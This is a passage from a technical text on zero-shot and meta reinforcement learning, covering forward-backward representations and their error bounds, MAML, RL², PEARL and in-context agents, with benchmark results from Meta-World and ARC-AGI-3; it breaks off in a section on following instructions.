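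The *successor measure* extends visit counts to continuous spaces without choosing features. For any set of states $X$, $M^\pi(s,a,X)$ is the expected discounted time that the agent will spend in $X$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It is convenient to compare this time with how common the states are in the training data. Write $\rho$ for the distribution of states in the data and $m^\pi(s,a,s^+)$ for the ratio of the two, so that

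$$Q^{\pi}_r(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s^{+}\sim\rho}\big[m^{\pi}(s,a,s^{+})\,r(s^{+})\big].$$

The contrastive critic in the previous section learned the logarithm of essentially this ratio for the mixture of behaviours in its memory. In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) aimed to learn the ratio for the optimal policies of all rewards at once.

Their agent has a whole family of policies $\pi_z$, one for each task vector $z$ of $d$ numbers. A *forward* network $F(s,a,z)$ summarises where the agent will go from $s$ after action $a$ if it then follows $\pi_z$. A *backward* network $B(s^+)$ summarises how the agent can get to $s^+$. Both produce lists of $d$ numbers, and together they have to meet two conditions for every $z$:

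$$m^{\pi_z}(s,a,s^{+})=F(s,a,z)^\top B(s^{+}),\qquad \pi_z(s)=\arg\max_a F(s,a,z)^\top z.$$

At test time, the reward determines the task vector through one average over states from the training data:

$$z_r=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\big[r(s)\,B(s)\big].$$

To see why this should give the right policy, substitute the factorisation into the formula for the value. Since $F$ does not depend on $s^+$, it comes out of the average:

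$$Q^{\pi_z}_r(s,a)=F(s,a,z)^\top\,\mathbb{E}_{s^{+}\sim\rho}\big[B(s^{+})\,r(s^{+})\big]=F(s,a,z)^\top z_r.$$

This holds for every policy in the family, including the one with $z=z_r$. That policy's value for taking action $a$ in state $s$ is $F(s,a,z_r)^\top z_r$, and by the second condition it always takes the action that maximises this value. By a standard result, a policy that always takes the best action according to its own value function is optimal.

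In the house, suppose the data are split evenly between the kitchen and the study. We can ignore the hall because it has no reward. Let $B$ be (2, 0) for the kitchen and (0, 2) for the study, and let $F$ be (1, 0) for entering the kitchen and (0, 1) for entering the study. Entering the kitchen then gives a ratio of 2 for the kitchen. Multiplying this by the kitchen's half share of the data gives the correct discounted time, 1. The user's reward gives $z_r=\tfrac12(0.2)(2,0)+\tfrac12(0.7)(0,2)=(0.2,\,0.7)$, and the values of the two actions are again 0.2 and 0.7. The one-way doors make $F$ independent of $z$ here, but $F$ normally depends on where the policy goes next.

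Training uses recorded moves $(s,a,s')$ and no rewards. At each step, the algorithm draws a random task vector $z$, a batch of moves and a separate batch of states $s^+$, and adjusts the networks to reduce

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(F(s,a,z)^\top B(s^{+})-\gamma\,\bar F(s',a',z)^\top\bar B(s^{+})\big)^2\Big]-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[F(s,a,z)^\top B(s)\big],$$

where $a'$ is the action that $\pi_z$ takes in $s'$, and the bars mark slowly updated copies of the networks, which keep the target steady. The squared term makes the predicted visits from $s$ agree with the discounted predictions from the next state. The last term raises the prediction for $s$ itself, because the agent is there now. Every move ends in some state, so every move carries information, and the method avoids the sparse-reward problem that made hindsight relabelling necessary. An additional term fixes the scale of $B$, since doubling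 $B$ and halving $F$ would leave every product the same.

### One average, many kinds of request

If the user wants the agent to reach a state $g$, the average reduces to $z=B(g)$, up to a scale that does not affect the policy. The same arithmetic covers requests that a goal-conditioned agent cannot take. Touati and Ollivier asked for the nearer of two goals with $z=B(g_0)+B(g_1)$. To specify a goal together with forbidden places $g_1,\dots,g_k$, they used

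$$z=B(g_0)-\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{k}B(g_i),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Adding task vectors does not amount to adding up two finished behaviours. The agent passes the sum through $F$ again, and $F$ can return a route that is optimal for neither goal alone.

They tried these requests in mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pacman. They show example trajectories that reach the goal and avoid the forbidden places, but give no success rate. A penalty also differs from a prohibition, because if $\lambda$ is small, a short cut through a forbidden place may still earn more total reward than going around it.

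On plain goal-reaching tasks, the forward-backward agent's results improved with the dimension $d$ across the environments, and at the best $d$ it matched agents built only for reaching goals. In Ms. Pacman, where the goals were 148 positions on the screen and the agent had to avoid monsters, it learned faster than goal-conditioned Q-learning with hindsight relabelling. Without relabelling, Q-learning failed completely.

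A small $d$ blurs the reward. In a four-room maze with $d=25$, the agent often stopped right next to its goal. Touati and Ollivier expect this, because a short list of numbers captures long-range movement before local detail. A penalty on a narrow strip of floor would presumably blur in the same way, which would matter more than stopping one square from the goal.

### Why the theorem needs an exact factorisation

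The derivation above replaces $m^{\pi_z}$ with $F^\top B$ at every state where the reward is not zero. If the two differ, $F^\top z_r$ is no longer the value of the policy, and the agent maximises the wrong quantity. Touati and Ollivier bound the damage. If the average error of $F^\top B$ over the data is at most $\varepsilon$ from every starting point, then the return falls short of the optimum by at most

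$$\frac{3\,\varepsilon\,\lVert r\rVert_\infty}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\lVert r\rVert_\infty$ is the largest reward in absolute size. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between −1 and 1, the true ratio averages 100 over the data, so an error of 1 is only one per cent of the average. Yet the bound is then 300, while no two returns can differ by more than 200. The guarantee degrades smoothly, but for realistic errors it may rule out nothing.

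An exact factorisation also needs a very large $d$. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove that in a finite world where rewards can depend on both state and action, $d$ must be at least the number of state-action pairs. This is because the successor measure, written as a square matrix with one row per pair, has full rank, while a matrix built from products of lists of length $d$ has rank at most $d$. For a maze with 104 squares and four actions, $d$ must be at least 416. For a continuous world it would have to be infinite, so no neural network can represent the factorisation exactly.

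With any smaller $d$, some rewards have an average $\mathbb{E}[r(s)B(s)]$ of exactly zero, and the agent treats them as no reward, as the robot did with the cellar. Scaling up such a reward scales up its true value but leaves the prediction at zero, so the error across all rewards has no upper limit. The method may still work on the rewards people actually ask for, but the claim "optimal for any reward" applies to an idealised version of it, not to a trained network.

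Training may not reach even the best approximation. The visits that $F$ predicts depend on the policy, and the policy depends on $F$, so the usual proof that repeated updates settle on one answer does not apply. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach describe convergence as an open problem. They tested convergence in a world with three states and three actions, small enough that they could calculate the right answers. After 100,000 training steps, the learned visit ratios and policies were still measurably wrong. The predictions also changed in the wrong way when they rescaled the reward, which should not affect the choice of action.

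Their alternative, *one-step* forward-backward learning, estimates visits only for the policy that collected the data. This removes the circular dependency, and in the same small world the errors fell to one part in ten million or less. At test time, the agent chooses the action that would be best if it followed the data-collecting policy from then on. This is one step of policy improvement, so the resulting behaviour isn't guaranteed to be optimal when a task needs several.

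The simpler method nevertheless did better in most of their tests. Average scores rose from 246 to 645 for a simulated four-legged robot and from 271 to 378 for a running "cheetah", but fell from 400 to 379 for a two-legged walker. The method was weak at reaching goals. It scored 3 when a robot arm had to move a cube to a target, compared with 30 for a method that learns distances between states, so an agent that can accept any reward may still do worse than one specialised for the task.

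### Where the error comes from

Di Ventura and colleagues divide the gap between the optimal return and the return an agent achieves into three parts. *Reward error* arises when the task vector does not capture the reward, as with the cellar. *Inference error* arises when the agent cannot work out the best policy from what it has learned, for instance because the library of policies contains nothing suitable. *Approximation error* arises when the learned quantities are themselves wrong, because data and network capacity are limited. The gap is at most a weighted sum:

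$$\lVert Q^{*}_r-Q^{\tilde\pi}_r\rVert\le C_1\,\varepsilon_{\text{inference}}+C_2\,\varepsilon_{\text{reward}}+C_3\,\varepsilon_{\text{approximation}}.$$

They measured all the terms in a maze of four rooms, with 104 squares and a discount factor of 0.95, where they could compute the correct values. The table shows how each error changed as they increased the number of features or the length of the task vector, $d$.

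| Method | Inference error | Reward error | Approximation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successor features with a library of policies | rises, if the library stays the same size | falls to zero | small |
| Universal successor features | none | falls to zero | larger, and rises |
| Forward-backward | largest part, but falls | none | larger, and rises |

The total was similar for all three methods. More features describe the reward better but enlarge the space of tasks that a fixed library has to cover. A single network that covers all tasks needs no library, but it has to generalise between tasks and gets some of them wrong.

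The zero in the forward-backward row partly reflects how the analysis classifies errors. A short task vector still loses information about the reward, but the analysis treats this loss as a defect in the factorisation and so counts it as inference error. The experiment is also much simpler than most uses of these methods. The maze is deterministic, the rewards are smooth bumps around a goal, and the agent's models are simple formulas instead of deep networks. The experiment supports the claim that these errors trade off, but it provides little evidence about which method would do best on a robot.

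When a user's reward differs greatly from those in training, the cause of failure depends on the method. A policy library does not contain the right policy. Universal successor features and forward-backward networks still give the agent a task vector for the new reward, but the agent's predictions for that vector are poor. The second failure may be harder to detect, because the agent follows the same procedure as it would for a familiar reward.

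### How much computation zero-shot allows

All these methods do some computation at test time, so where to draw the line for "zero-shot" is a practical question. A forward-backward agent averages $r(s)B(s)$ over a sample and then runs its policy. This takes the same amount of computation however many behaviours the agent has stored, so it meets the strict requirement of instant extraction. Universal successor features also meet it, using a least-squares fit instead of the average. Generalised policy improvement does not, because its computation grows with the number of stored behaviours. Neither does the *proto successor measure*, which finds the best policy by solving an optimisation problem over the visits it has learned to represent.

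Di Ventura and colleagues argue that a method that trains without any rewards, even made-up ones, must search at test time to guarantee an optimal policy. An agent can skip the search and keep the guarantee only if training has already matched each policy to the reward it is best for, as forward-backward training does with random task vectors. One-step learning does neither the search nor the matching, so it doesn't guarantee an optimal policy.

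For a user, extracting a policy instantly probably matters less than whether the agent must act in the world before it can do the task well. Searching through stored policies takes time, but it does not require a robot to learn by physical trial and error.

### Behavioural foundation models

A *behavioural foundation model* is an agent pre-trained without task rewards that a user can prompt at test time with a reward, a goal or a motion. The forward-backward method suits this because it turns every prompt into a task vector $z$. For example, an agent can copy a recorded movement by treating each upcoming frame as a goal and updating $z$ as the recording plays.

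Tirinzoni and colleagues applied the approach to a simulated human body with their model Meta Motivo (*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, 2025). BFM-Zero (2026) extended it to a physical humanoid robot, the Unitree G1.

Meta Motivo's training also keeps its behaviour close to recordings of human movement. The recordings show how to move, which a reward for position doesn't specify, but they don't show what to avoid on the way.

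### What the agent needs from its user and its data

A user who can write down the reward as a formula can compute it directly on stored states. Otherwise someone or something has to score a sample of states, which should come from the same distribution as the training data. Touati and Ollivier note that if the reward is available only by observation, the agent must run its exploration policy again to collect scores. Rare rewards require many samples. If one state in 10,000 carries a reward, a random sample of 1,000 states misses it about 90 per cent of the time, and the agent then computes $z=0$. *Optimistic task inference* tries to reduce the number of scores needed by letting the agent choose where to collect them, favouring behaviour that would earn a high reward if the uncertain part of the reward turned out to be favourable.

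The task vector can change only the reward. Suppose somebody locks the study door after training. $F$ still predicts that the action "enter the study" leads to the study, so the robot keeps pushing at the door for its 0.7. No choice of $z$ can represent the lock. To cope with changed dynamics, an agent needs another input that describes them, or a way to infer them from the results of its actions.

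Limited data cause errors even when the environment stays the same. The training loss uses the action $a'$ that the current policy would take in the next state. If that action is missing from the recorded data, nothing corrects the prediction for it. The policy picks the actions with the highest predictions, so it tends to pick those with the largest overestimates. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, looked for these errors in networks trained on recordings of a simulated walker. A considerable share of the learned visit ratios were negative, which is impossible for true ratios, and many were far too large.

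Jeen and colleagues had earlier proposed conservative versions of the method, which lower the predictions for unrecorded actions and raise them for recorded ones. Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues found that this moved the predictions towards plausible values but left a large bias. Their own method, BREEZE, estimates the value of the next state only from actions that appear in the data. It fits a value $V(s,z)$ to $F(s,a,z)^\top z$ with a loss that penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates, so that $V$ ends up near the best recorded action. The policy then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to the better ones:

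$$\pi_z(a\mid s)\propto\mu(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\alpha\,[F(s,a,z)^\top z-V(s,z)]\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the policy that collected the data, and a larger $\alpha$ puts more weight on value and less on imitation. An action that $\mu$ never takes gets probability zero.

BREEZE also uses more expressive networks, and it achieved the best or nearly the best results on simulated bodies and kitchen tasks. Simply enlarging the original networks gave no measurable gain. The drawback of such caution is that the agent cannot take an action in a given state unless its data contain that action in that state, even if the action would earn a high reward under the new function.

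### When the formula picks the wrong policy

The average $\mathbb{E}[r(s)B(s)]$ can also return a poor task vector when a better one exists. For a walking reward, the family of policies might include one that walks well, while errors in $B$ lead to one that stumbles. Sikchi and colleagues (2025) proposed two methods that correct the task vector through practice. LoLA samples task vectors near the original, runs the policy for each one for a number of steps and moves towards those that earned more reward. ReLA learns a correction for the part of the reward that $B$ cannot express, and uses it to adjust $z$. Both methods leave the pre-trained networks unchanged and improve behaviour, but they are no longer zero-shot because the agent must act in the new task.

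Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, improve the task vector from stored data instead. They start from the ratio $w_z(s,a)$ between how often $\pi_z$ would visit a state-action pair and how often it occurs in the data. A ratio of 3 means that the policy would be there three times as often. If the data carry rewards, weighting each reward by this ratio gives an estimate of what the policy would earn, without running it. Estimating the ratio usually takes a separate optimisation for each policy, but a forward-backward model already contains it:

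$$w_z(s,a)\approx(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0,a_0}\big[F(s_0,a_0,z)\big]^\top B(s,a),$$

where $s_0$ and $a_0$ are the states and actions with which episodes begin. The agent then adjusts $z$ step by step to increase the estimated return. Penalties keep the ratios moderate and $z$ close to its starting point.

Asadulaev and colleagues report consistent gains on humanoid motion tracking, simulated robot control and long goal-reaching tasks. A weakness is that the method computes the ratios with the same $F$ and $B$ whose errors produced the poor vector. The penalties limit how much those errors can distort the search but cannot remove them. The networks stay fixed and the agent gets no practice, but the method runs an optimisation for every new task, so it does not meet the strict definition, which requires instant extraction.

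### Objectives that are not sums of rewards

Everything so far assumes that what the user wants can be expressed as a sum of fixed rewards, one for each visit to a state. Suppose a user wants a quadcopter to divide its time equally between the four corners of a building. If every corner has the same reward, the best policy is to hover at one of them, because flying between corners earns no reward. The user's goal depends on the whole pattern of visits, so no reward on positions alone can express it.

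*Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) covers any objective that is a differentiable function $f(M^\pi)$ of the visits. Ordinary rewards are the special case in which $f$ is linear. Other cases include exploring as evenly as possible and matching a demonstrator's visits.

A standard forward-backward agent can miss the solution to such problems even if its training is perfect. Bagatella and colleagues show this with a world that has one state and two actions, where the objective is to make the choice of action as unpredictable as possible. The optimal policy picks each action half of the time. For an ordinary reward, however, some deterministic policy is always optimal. If both actions give the same reward, every policy is optimal, but an agent that takes the highest-valued action can always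 choose the same one, so its family of policies may not include the even mixture.

Their soft version adds a bonus for randomness to the reward during training, so that the family includes policies with every degree of randomness. They rescale the task vectors to fit inside a ball, where the centre represents the uniformly random policy and vectors near the surface represent almost deterministic policies, like those of the original method. If training is exact, then for any differentiable objective, some vector in the ball gives a policy arbitrarily close to optimal.

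The theorem does not identify that vector, and these objectives have no average like $\mathbb{E}[r(s)B(s)]$ from which to compute it. At test time, the agent therefore tries many task vectors, uses $F$ and $B$ to estimate which states each policy would visit, and keeps the vector with the best score. This search needs no interaction with the environment, but it may stop at a mediocre vector, and its scores are only as accurate as the learned predictions of state visits.

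## Inferring the task from experience

Sometimes an agent isn't told its task and has to infer it from the results of its own actions, usually over several episodes in which the task stays the same. For example, a household robot may learn what its owner wants only from approval and complaints, or an agent may have to play a game without being given the rules. This is harder than computing a task vector from states that somebody has already scored, because the agent sees a reward only if it takes the action that earns it.

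### Two doors and a desk

A robot stands in a hall with two doors and a desk, and makes one choice per episode. One door leads to a reward of 10 and the other to nothing, while working at the desk always gives 6. The door with the reward defines the task, which stays the same for $k$ episodes. At the start, each door is equally likely to be the right one.

With a single episode, the desk is best, because opening a door earns only 5 on average. With two episodes, the robot should open a door first. The robot will then know which door has the reward, so it can expect to earn 5 + 10 = 15 in total, compared with 12 at the desk. Over $k$ episodes, this strategy earns $5+10(k-1)=10k-5$ on average. A robot that had been told the task would earn $10k$, which is 5 more.

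Now suppose the wrong door opens onto a staircase, and a fall gives a reward of $-40$. The first attempt then has an expected return of $(10-40)/2=-15$, and the expected total over $k$ episodes is $10k-25$, which exceeds the desk's $6k$ once $k$ is at least 7. A robot that maximises its average return over seven episodes therefore opens a door, with an even chance of falling. Only a separate constraint, which some meta-learning methods add, would rule this out.

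If one door has a small window and looking through it reduces the reward by 1, the robot can earn $10k-1$ and never fall. Whether it learns to look depends on how it represents its uncertainty.

### Adjusting the weights from a good starting point

Finn, Abbeel and Levine introduced *model-agnostic meta-learning*, or MAML, in 2017. The agent practises on the new task for a few episodes, then takes one or more ordinary learning steps. Training searches for initial weights $w$ from which those steps work well:

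$$w'_\theta=w+\alpha\nabla_w J(w,\theta),\qquad \max_w\;\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[J(w'_\theta,\theta)\big].$$

The left-hand formula adapts the weights to task $\theta$ by moving them in the direction that raises the return. The right-hand formula scores the initial weights by the return after that move, so training has to differentiate through the learning step.

In a version of the two-door example without the desk or the staircase, a single weight $w$ sets the probability of choosing the left door to $\sigma(w)$, the same function that turned scores into probabilities in contrastive learning. Before adaptation, every $w$ has an average return of 5 across the two tasks, so no starting point looks better than another by this measure. After adaptation, the returns differ. From $w=0$, a step with $\alpha=1$ moves the weight by 2.5 towards the correct door, which the robot then chooses 92 per cent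 of the time. At $w=4$, the robot almost always goes left and $\sigma$ is nearly flat, so the step is only about 0.18. If the right-hand door is correct, the robot still goes left 98 per cent of the time after this step.

The example uses the exact gradient, but a real agent has to estimate it from its practice episodes. What the agent discovers in those episodes depends on how the initial policy explores. The weights also change for each task, so an auditor would have to verify them each time.

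### Carrying experience in a recurrent state

In RL², which Duan and colleagues proposed in 2016, the weights stay fixed at test time. The policy is a *recurrent* network, which keeps a list of numbers $h$ as its memory and updates it at every step:

$$h_t=f_w(h_{t-1},s_t,a_{t-1},r_{t-1}),\qquad a_t\sim\pi_w(\cdot\mid h_t).$$

The reward $r_{t-1}$ is one of the network's inputs, so the robot can respond to it directly. If the robot opens the left door and gets no reward, $h$ changes, and the changed $h$ can lead it to the right door in the next episode.

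Training draws a task, clears the memory $h$, runs $k$ episodes without clearing it again, and adjusts $w$ to raise the total reward. The robot learns to explore because this total includes the later episodes, when it can use what it found earlier. Opening a door in the first episode earns less on average than staying at the desk, but a standard learning algorithm still reinforces it because it raises the total. If the memory were cleared after every episode, the robot would learn to stay at the desk.

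### Keeping an explicit belief over tasks

The memory of an RL² agent can hold anything that helped during training, and it is hard to tell from the outside what the agent has concluded. An alternative is to maintain a *belief* $b(\theta)$, a probability for each possible task, and update it by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(\theta)\propto b(\theta)\,p(r,s'\mid s,a,\theta).$$

Suppose the correct door gives a reward in 80 per cent of episodes and the wrong one in 20 per cent. After one reward behind the left door, the probability that the left door is correct rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and after a second it is about 0.94.

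With realistic tasks, the agent cannot list every $\theta$, so it learns a belief over task vectors $z$ instead. PEARL, from Rakelly and colleagues (2019), uses a network that turns each recorded move into a bell curve over $z$. Multiplying the curves gives a belief that narrows as evidence accumulates. The agent then uses *posterior sampling*: it draws one $z$ from this belief, acts as if that $z$ were the true task, and then updates the belief.

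Posterior sampling explores, since an uncertain robot will sometimes draw "left" and sometimes "right". But an ideal posterior sampler never looks through the window, because once it has drawn "left", it acts as if left were certainly correct, and looking would waste 1. It never works at the desk either, even when there is only one episode and the wrong door leads to the staircase.

VariBAD, which Zintgraf and colleagues published in 2020, gives the policy a belief about the current task, expressed as a mean and a spread. A recurrent network computes the belief, and a second network is trained to predict rewards and next states from it, including future ones, so the belief must contain what distinguishes one task from another. The policy can then learn to gather information when the spread is wide and to act on the likeliest task when it is narrow. With an exact belief and a perfect policy,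 this would give the best possible trade-off between gathering information and earning reward.

"Best possible" is relative to the tasks the agent considers possible. Bayes' rule multiplies a task's prior probability, so a task that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the agent observes. If an agent with exact beliefs considers only two doors as places for the reward, it will never infer that the reward is in the desk drawer. A learned belief is only approximate and might update differently, but nothing in training makes it update correctly.

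### In-context reinforcement learning

Most recent work replaces the recurrent network with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. A recurrent network compresses its past into a list of fixed length, whereas a transformer can consult all the stored steps each time it acts. *Beyond Linear Attention* (2026) notes that the weights do not change at test time, so any adjustment must come from the forward pass, the computation that turns the network's input into its output. Researchers call this kind of adaptation *in-context reinforcement learning*.

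*Algorithm distillation*, which Laskin and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2022, teaches this by imitation. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm first learns many tasks separately, and the researchers record everything it does, from its early, poor episodes to its later, better ones. They then train a transformer to predict each action from the steps before it, across many episodes. Because behaviour improves over the course of each record, predicting the next action well means predicting a slightly improved policy. On a new task, the transformer starts with an empty history, adds its own actions and rewards, and, if the method works, improves as the history grows.

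The *decision-pretrained transformer* (Lee and colleagues, 2023) learns from correct answers instead. Each training example contains a state, some recorded moves from the same task in shuffled order, and the action an expert would take in that state. In the hall with two doors, half the examples with no recorded moves have the answer "left" and half have "right", so the transformer learns to give each a probability of 0.5. When the recorded moves show that the left door gave no reward, the answer is always "right". Drawing actions from these probabilities amounts to posterior sampling. The training answers never include the desk, because an expert who knows the task never chooses it.

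A transformer can run a learning algorithm internally even though its weights are fixed. Earlier theoretical work studied *temporal-difference* learning, a standard method that moves the estimated value of a state towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. It proved that in a simplified "linear" transformer with suitable weights, each layer performs one such update, so a deeper network performs more of them. *Beyond Linear Attention* extends this work to softmax attention, the standard kind, using weights built by hand, and tests a 15-layer network on 300 randomly generated problems. These results concern estimating the value of a given policy, and they don't show that any particular trained agent runs such an algorithm.

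### The Adaptive Agent

DeepMind's *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) applied the RL² approach at a much larger scale. Its Adaptive Agent, AdA, trained by trial and error in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with about $10^{40}$ possible tasks. Objects in XLand follow rules, such as two objects turning into a third when they touch. AdA receives a goal, but some or all of the rules may be hidden. For example, it might have to hold an object that does not exist yet, which requires experimenting to find out which objects produce it. The world resets after each trial, but the agent keeps its memory.

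AdA's design has three main parts: a very large and varied set of tasks, a transformer memory with up to 265 million weights, and an automatic curriculum that selects tasks neither too easy nor too hard for the agent. On unseen tasks designed by hand, AdA improved from trial to trial about as fast as human players. Larger networks, longer memories and richer task sets all helped. This was strong evidence that an agent can learn quickly in a complicated world without changing its weights. But AdA was given its goal, so the experiment mainly tested whether it could discover how the world works. Every test task also came from the same world as its training.

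### Hundreds of tasks in ten domains

By 2026, researchers were trying to make one in-context agent work across different kinds of machine. In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a decision-pretrained transformer with 928 million weights on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot arms, driving and heating control. They kept back 46 tasks for testing. They collected about 710 million steps of training data by adding varying amounts of noise to an expert's actions, then labelled each state with the action the expert would have taken.

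When actions are continuous, a network can average two good actions into a bad one. If the left door is at −30 degrees and the right one at +30, a network that expresses its uncertainty as a single bell curve will centre it at 0, and the robot walks into the wall between them. Polubarov and colleagues therefore use *flow matching*, in which a network starts from random noise and shifts it step by step into an action, so different noise can lead to different doors.

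They tested the agent on the 46 unseen tasks with and without demonstrations. With 2,500 steps of expert demonstration in its context, it reached 78 per cent of the expert's performance in energy management for groups of buildings and 92 to 102 per cent in three other domains, on a scale where random actions score 0. Because an agent can do well here by copying the demonstrations, a cold start with an empty context is the better test of task inference. The cold-start agent did about as well as the one with demonstrations in eight of the ten domains, and worse in the other two, which both involve robot manipulation.

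The eight successes may not require much exploration. In four domains, the agent reached nearly expert level in its first episode on the training tasks, which suggests that a good default policy accounts for most of its performance. Polubarov and colleagues conclude that exploration at test time remains limited. Posterior sampling may be partly responsible, since an agent using it never acts purely to gain information. The paper's summary score for each domain also leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results, so it would not show occasional serious failures.

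They also found that the agent's range of likely actions narrows as its context grows from nothing to 500 steps. Posterior sampling would produce this narrowing, but so would imitation, because the added steps came from the expert.

In-context learning lasts only as long as the context. When the history in *Vintix II* reaches its limit of about 4,000 steps, the oldest step drops out. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) proposes "Experience Distillation", which moves the improvements from in-context learning into the weights so that the agent no longer needs the history.

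### How well the methods infer new robot tasks

Meta-World's meta-learning track, unlike its multi-task track, holds out five kinds of task for testing. The agent trains on 10 or 45 kinds of manipulation, such as opening a drawer, and is then tested on the other five without being told what they are or where the goal is. Object and goal positions vary within each kind because, as Yu and colleagues explain, an agent could otherwise memorise that an object in one place is always a door and an object in another is always a drawer.

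The table gives the percentage success rates that Yu and colleagues reported in a 2021 update. They are averages of the best rate on each task, so they somewhat overstate performance.

| Method | 10 training tasks | Five new tasks | 45 training tasks | Five new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 44.4 | 31.6 | 40.7 | 39.9 |
| RL² | 86.9 | 35.8 | 70.0 | 33.3 |
| PEARL | 23.2 | 13.0 | 14.5 | 22.0 |

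RL² was by far the best on the tasks it had trained on, but lost most of this advantage on new ones. Plausibly, its memory had learned to recognise which training task it was facing, which helps little when the task is new. The five new tasks were chosen to resemble the training tasks, so they are a fairly easy test of generalisation.

Later results are hard to compare because the benchmark's reward functions changed without clear documentation. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) reran several methods with both versions of the rewards. For picking up and placing an object, the old reward rose to about 1,200 per step, while the new one stops at 10. RL² did much worse with the old rewards, probably because its network receives the raw reward as an input. With the new rewards, its results were statistically indistinguishable from MAML's.

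The mix-up also distorted rankings on the multi-task track. In a published comparison on ten tasks, the method MOORE scored 88.7 per cent and an older method, soft modularisation, scored 71.8. When McLean and colleagues ran both with the new rewards, MOORE scored 83.2 and soft modularisation 84.9.

More training tasks did not help much either. MAML's success rate on new tasks was about the same whether it trained on 10, 25 or 45 tasks. McLean and colleagues argue that even 45 kinds of task are too few and too different from one another, and that future benchmarks should cover the range between new goal positions and entirely new tasks.

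*Vintix II* shows the same gap. The cold-start agent reached 85 per cent of expert performance on familiar kinds of task with goal positions it had not trained on. Polubarov and colleagues kept the hidden goal in place between episodes, which earlier work with this kind of agent had failed to do. If the goal moves after every episode, what the agent learned about its position in the last one is useless. The cold-start agent fell behind in two cases, one of which was the five new kinds of task. Some researchers consider adaptation to these tasks unrealistic without extra information, because an arm that has never encountered a certain mechanism may not earn an informative reward in the time available.

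### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based puzzle games on a two-dimensional grid. The player isn't told the rules or the goal, so it has to find out what the actions do, work out what counts as winning, and then plan a way to win. The score depends on how many actions this takes compared with human players, so trying everything is a poor strategy.

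People can solve all the games. The best score by a leading AI model at the benchmark's release in March 2026 was 0.50 per cent, as recalculated in April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports lower scores for two later models, 0.43 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18 per cent for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

By September the results were very different. ARC Prize (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent on its Standard harness and 99.9 per cent on its Provider Adapter harness. A *harness* is the software that passes observations and actions between the model and the game. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

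Memory largely explains the difference between the two scores. On the Standard harness, Astra's results ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the Provider Adapter, they were at least 96.7 per cent, even with no extra reasoning. Erasing most of an RL² agent's recurrent state after each move would harm its performance in a similar way. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described the effect with GPT-5.6. In one game where no leading model on the official leaderboard got past the first level, GPT-5.6 solved all six levels once it could keep its reasoning. OpenAI has an interest in the more favourable harness, but ARC Prize's measurements confirm that the effect is large.

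Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that the top score, 99.9 per cent, depends on proprietary software that rival developers cannot use. This is a good reason not to rank different companies' models by that score, but it does not explain the rise in the Standard result from under 1 per cent to 62.7 per cent in six months.

Astra also needed little experience. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from machines. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public, whom ARC Prize did not select for skill at puzzles.

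Astra's notes, which show how it inferred the rules, record objects, coordinates and suspected mechanics in a compact notation of its own. In a separate test where it could also run code, it wrote programs that simulated each game. For a maze with moving guards, one program compared the simulation's predictions with what happened. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists an agent called Retrodict that requires such a check. A proposed rule must reproduce the recorded history before the agent takes another action. This is a crude form of Bayesian updating, because a rule that contradicts the history gets probability zero. Unlike an agent that keeps a belief over a fixed set of tasks, though, a language model can propose a rule that was not listed in advance.

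Tycho, another agent on that leaderboard, scored 100 per cent in July on the public games, which its developers could study in advance. Astra's scores instead come from games that ARC Prize does not publish. These games are new tasks, but they share a format with the public ones.

ARC Prize acknowledges that the games are also deterministic, with closed-ended rules and goals. A bad experiment usually wastes only a few actions, so an agent can score well by testing unfamiliar objects freely. The score doesn't measure whether the agent would check for danger first, for example by looking through the window before opening a door onto a staircase.

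## Following instructions in temporal logic and in natural language

The goals of the games in ARC-AGI-3 are hidden on purpose, but most users can say what they want. Their requests are often new arrangements of familiar parts. Three actions and seven kinds of object make 21 commands, and there are more than $10^{26}$ lists of twenty such commands. An agent can train on only a tiny share of these lists, so it has to learn the parts and how they combine.

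### New commands and longer lists

Oh, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in a three-dimensional world based on the video game Minecraft. Each command pairs an action with an object, such as "pick up the pig", and a network turns the pair into a task vector. The agent succeeded at 99.8 per cent of the commands it had trained on but only 34.8 per cent of new pairs. Oh and colleagues then added a term to the training objective that makes the vectors obey analogies:

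$$z(\text{visit, pig})-z(\text{visit, sheep})\approx z(\text{pick up, pig})-z(\text{pick up, sheep}).$$

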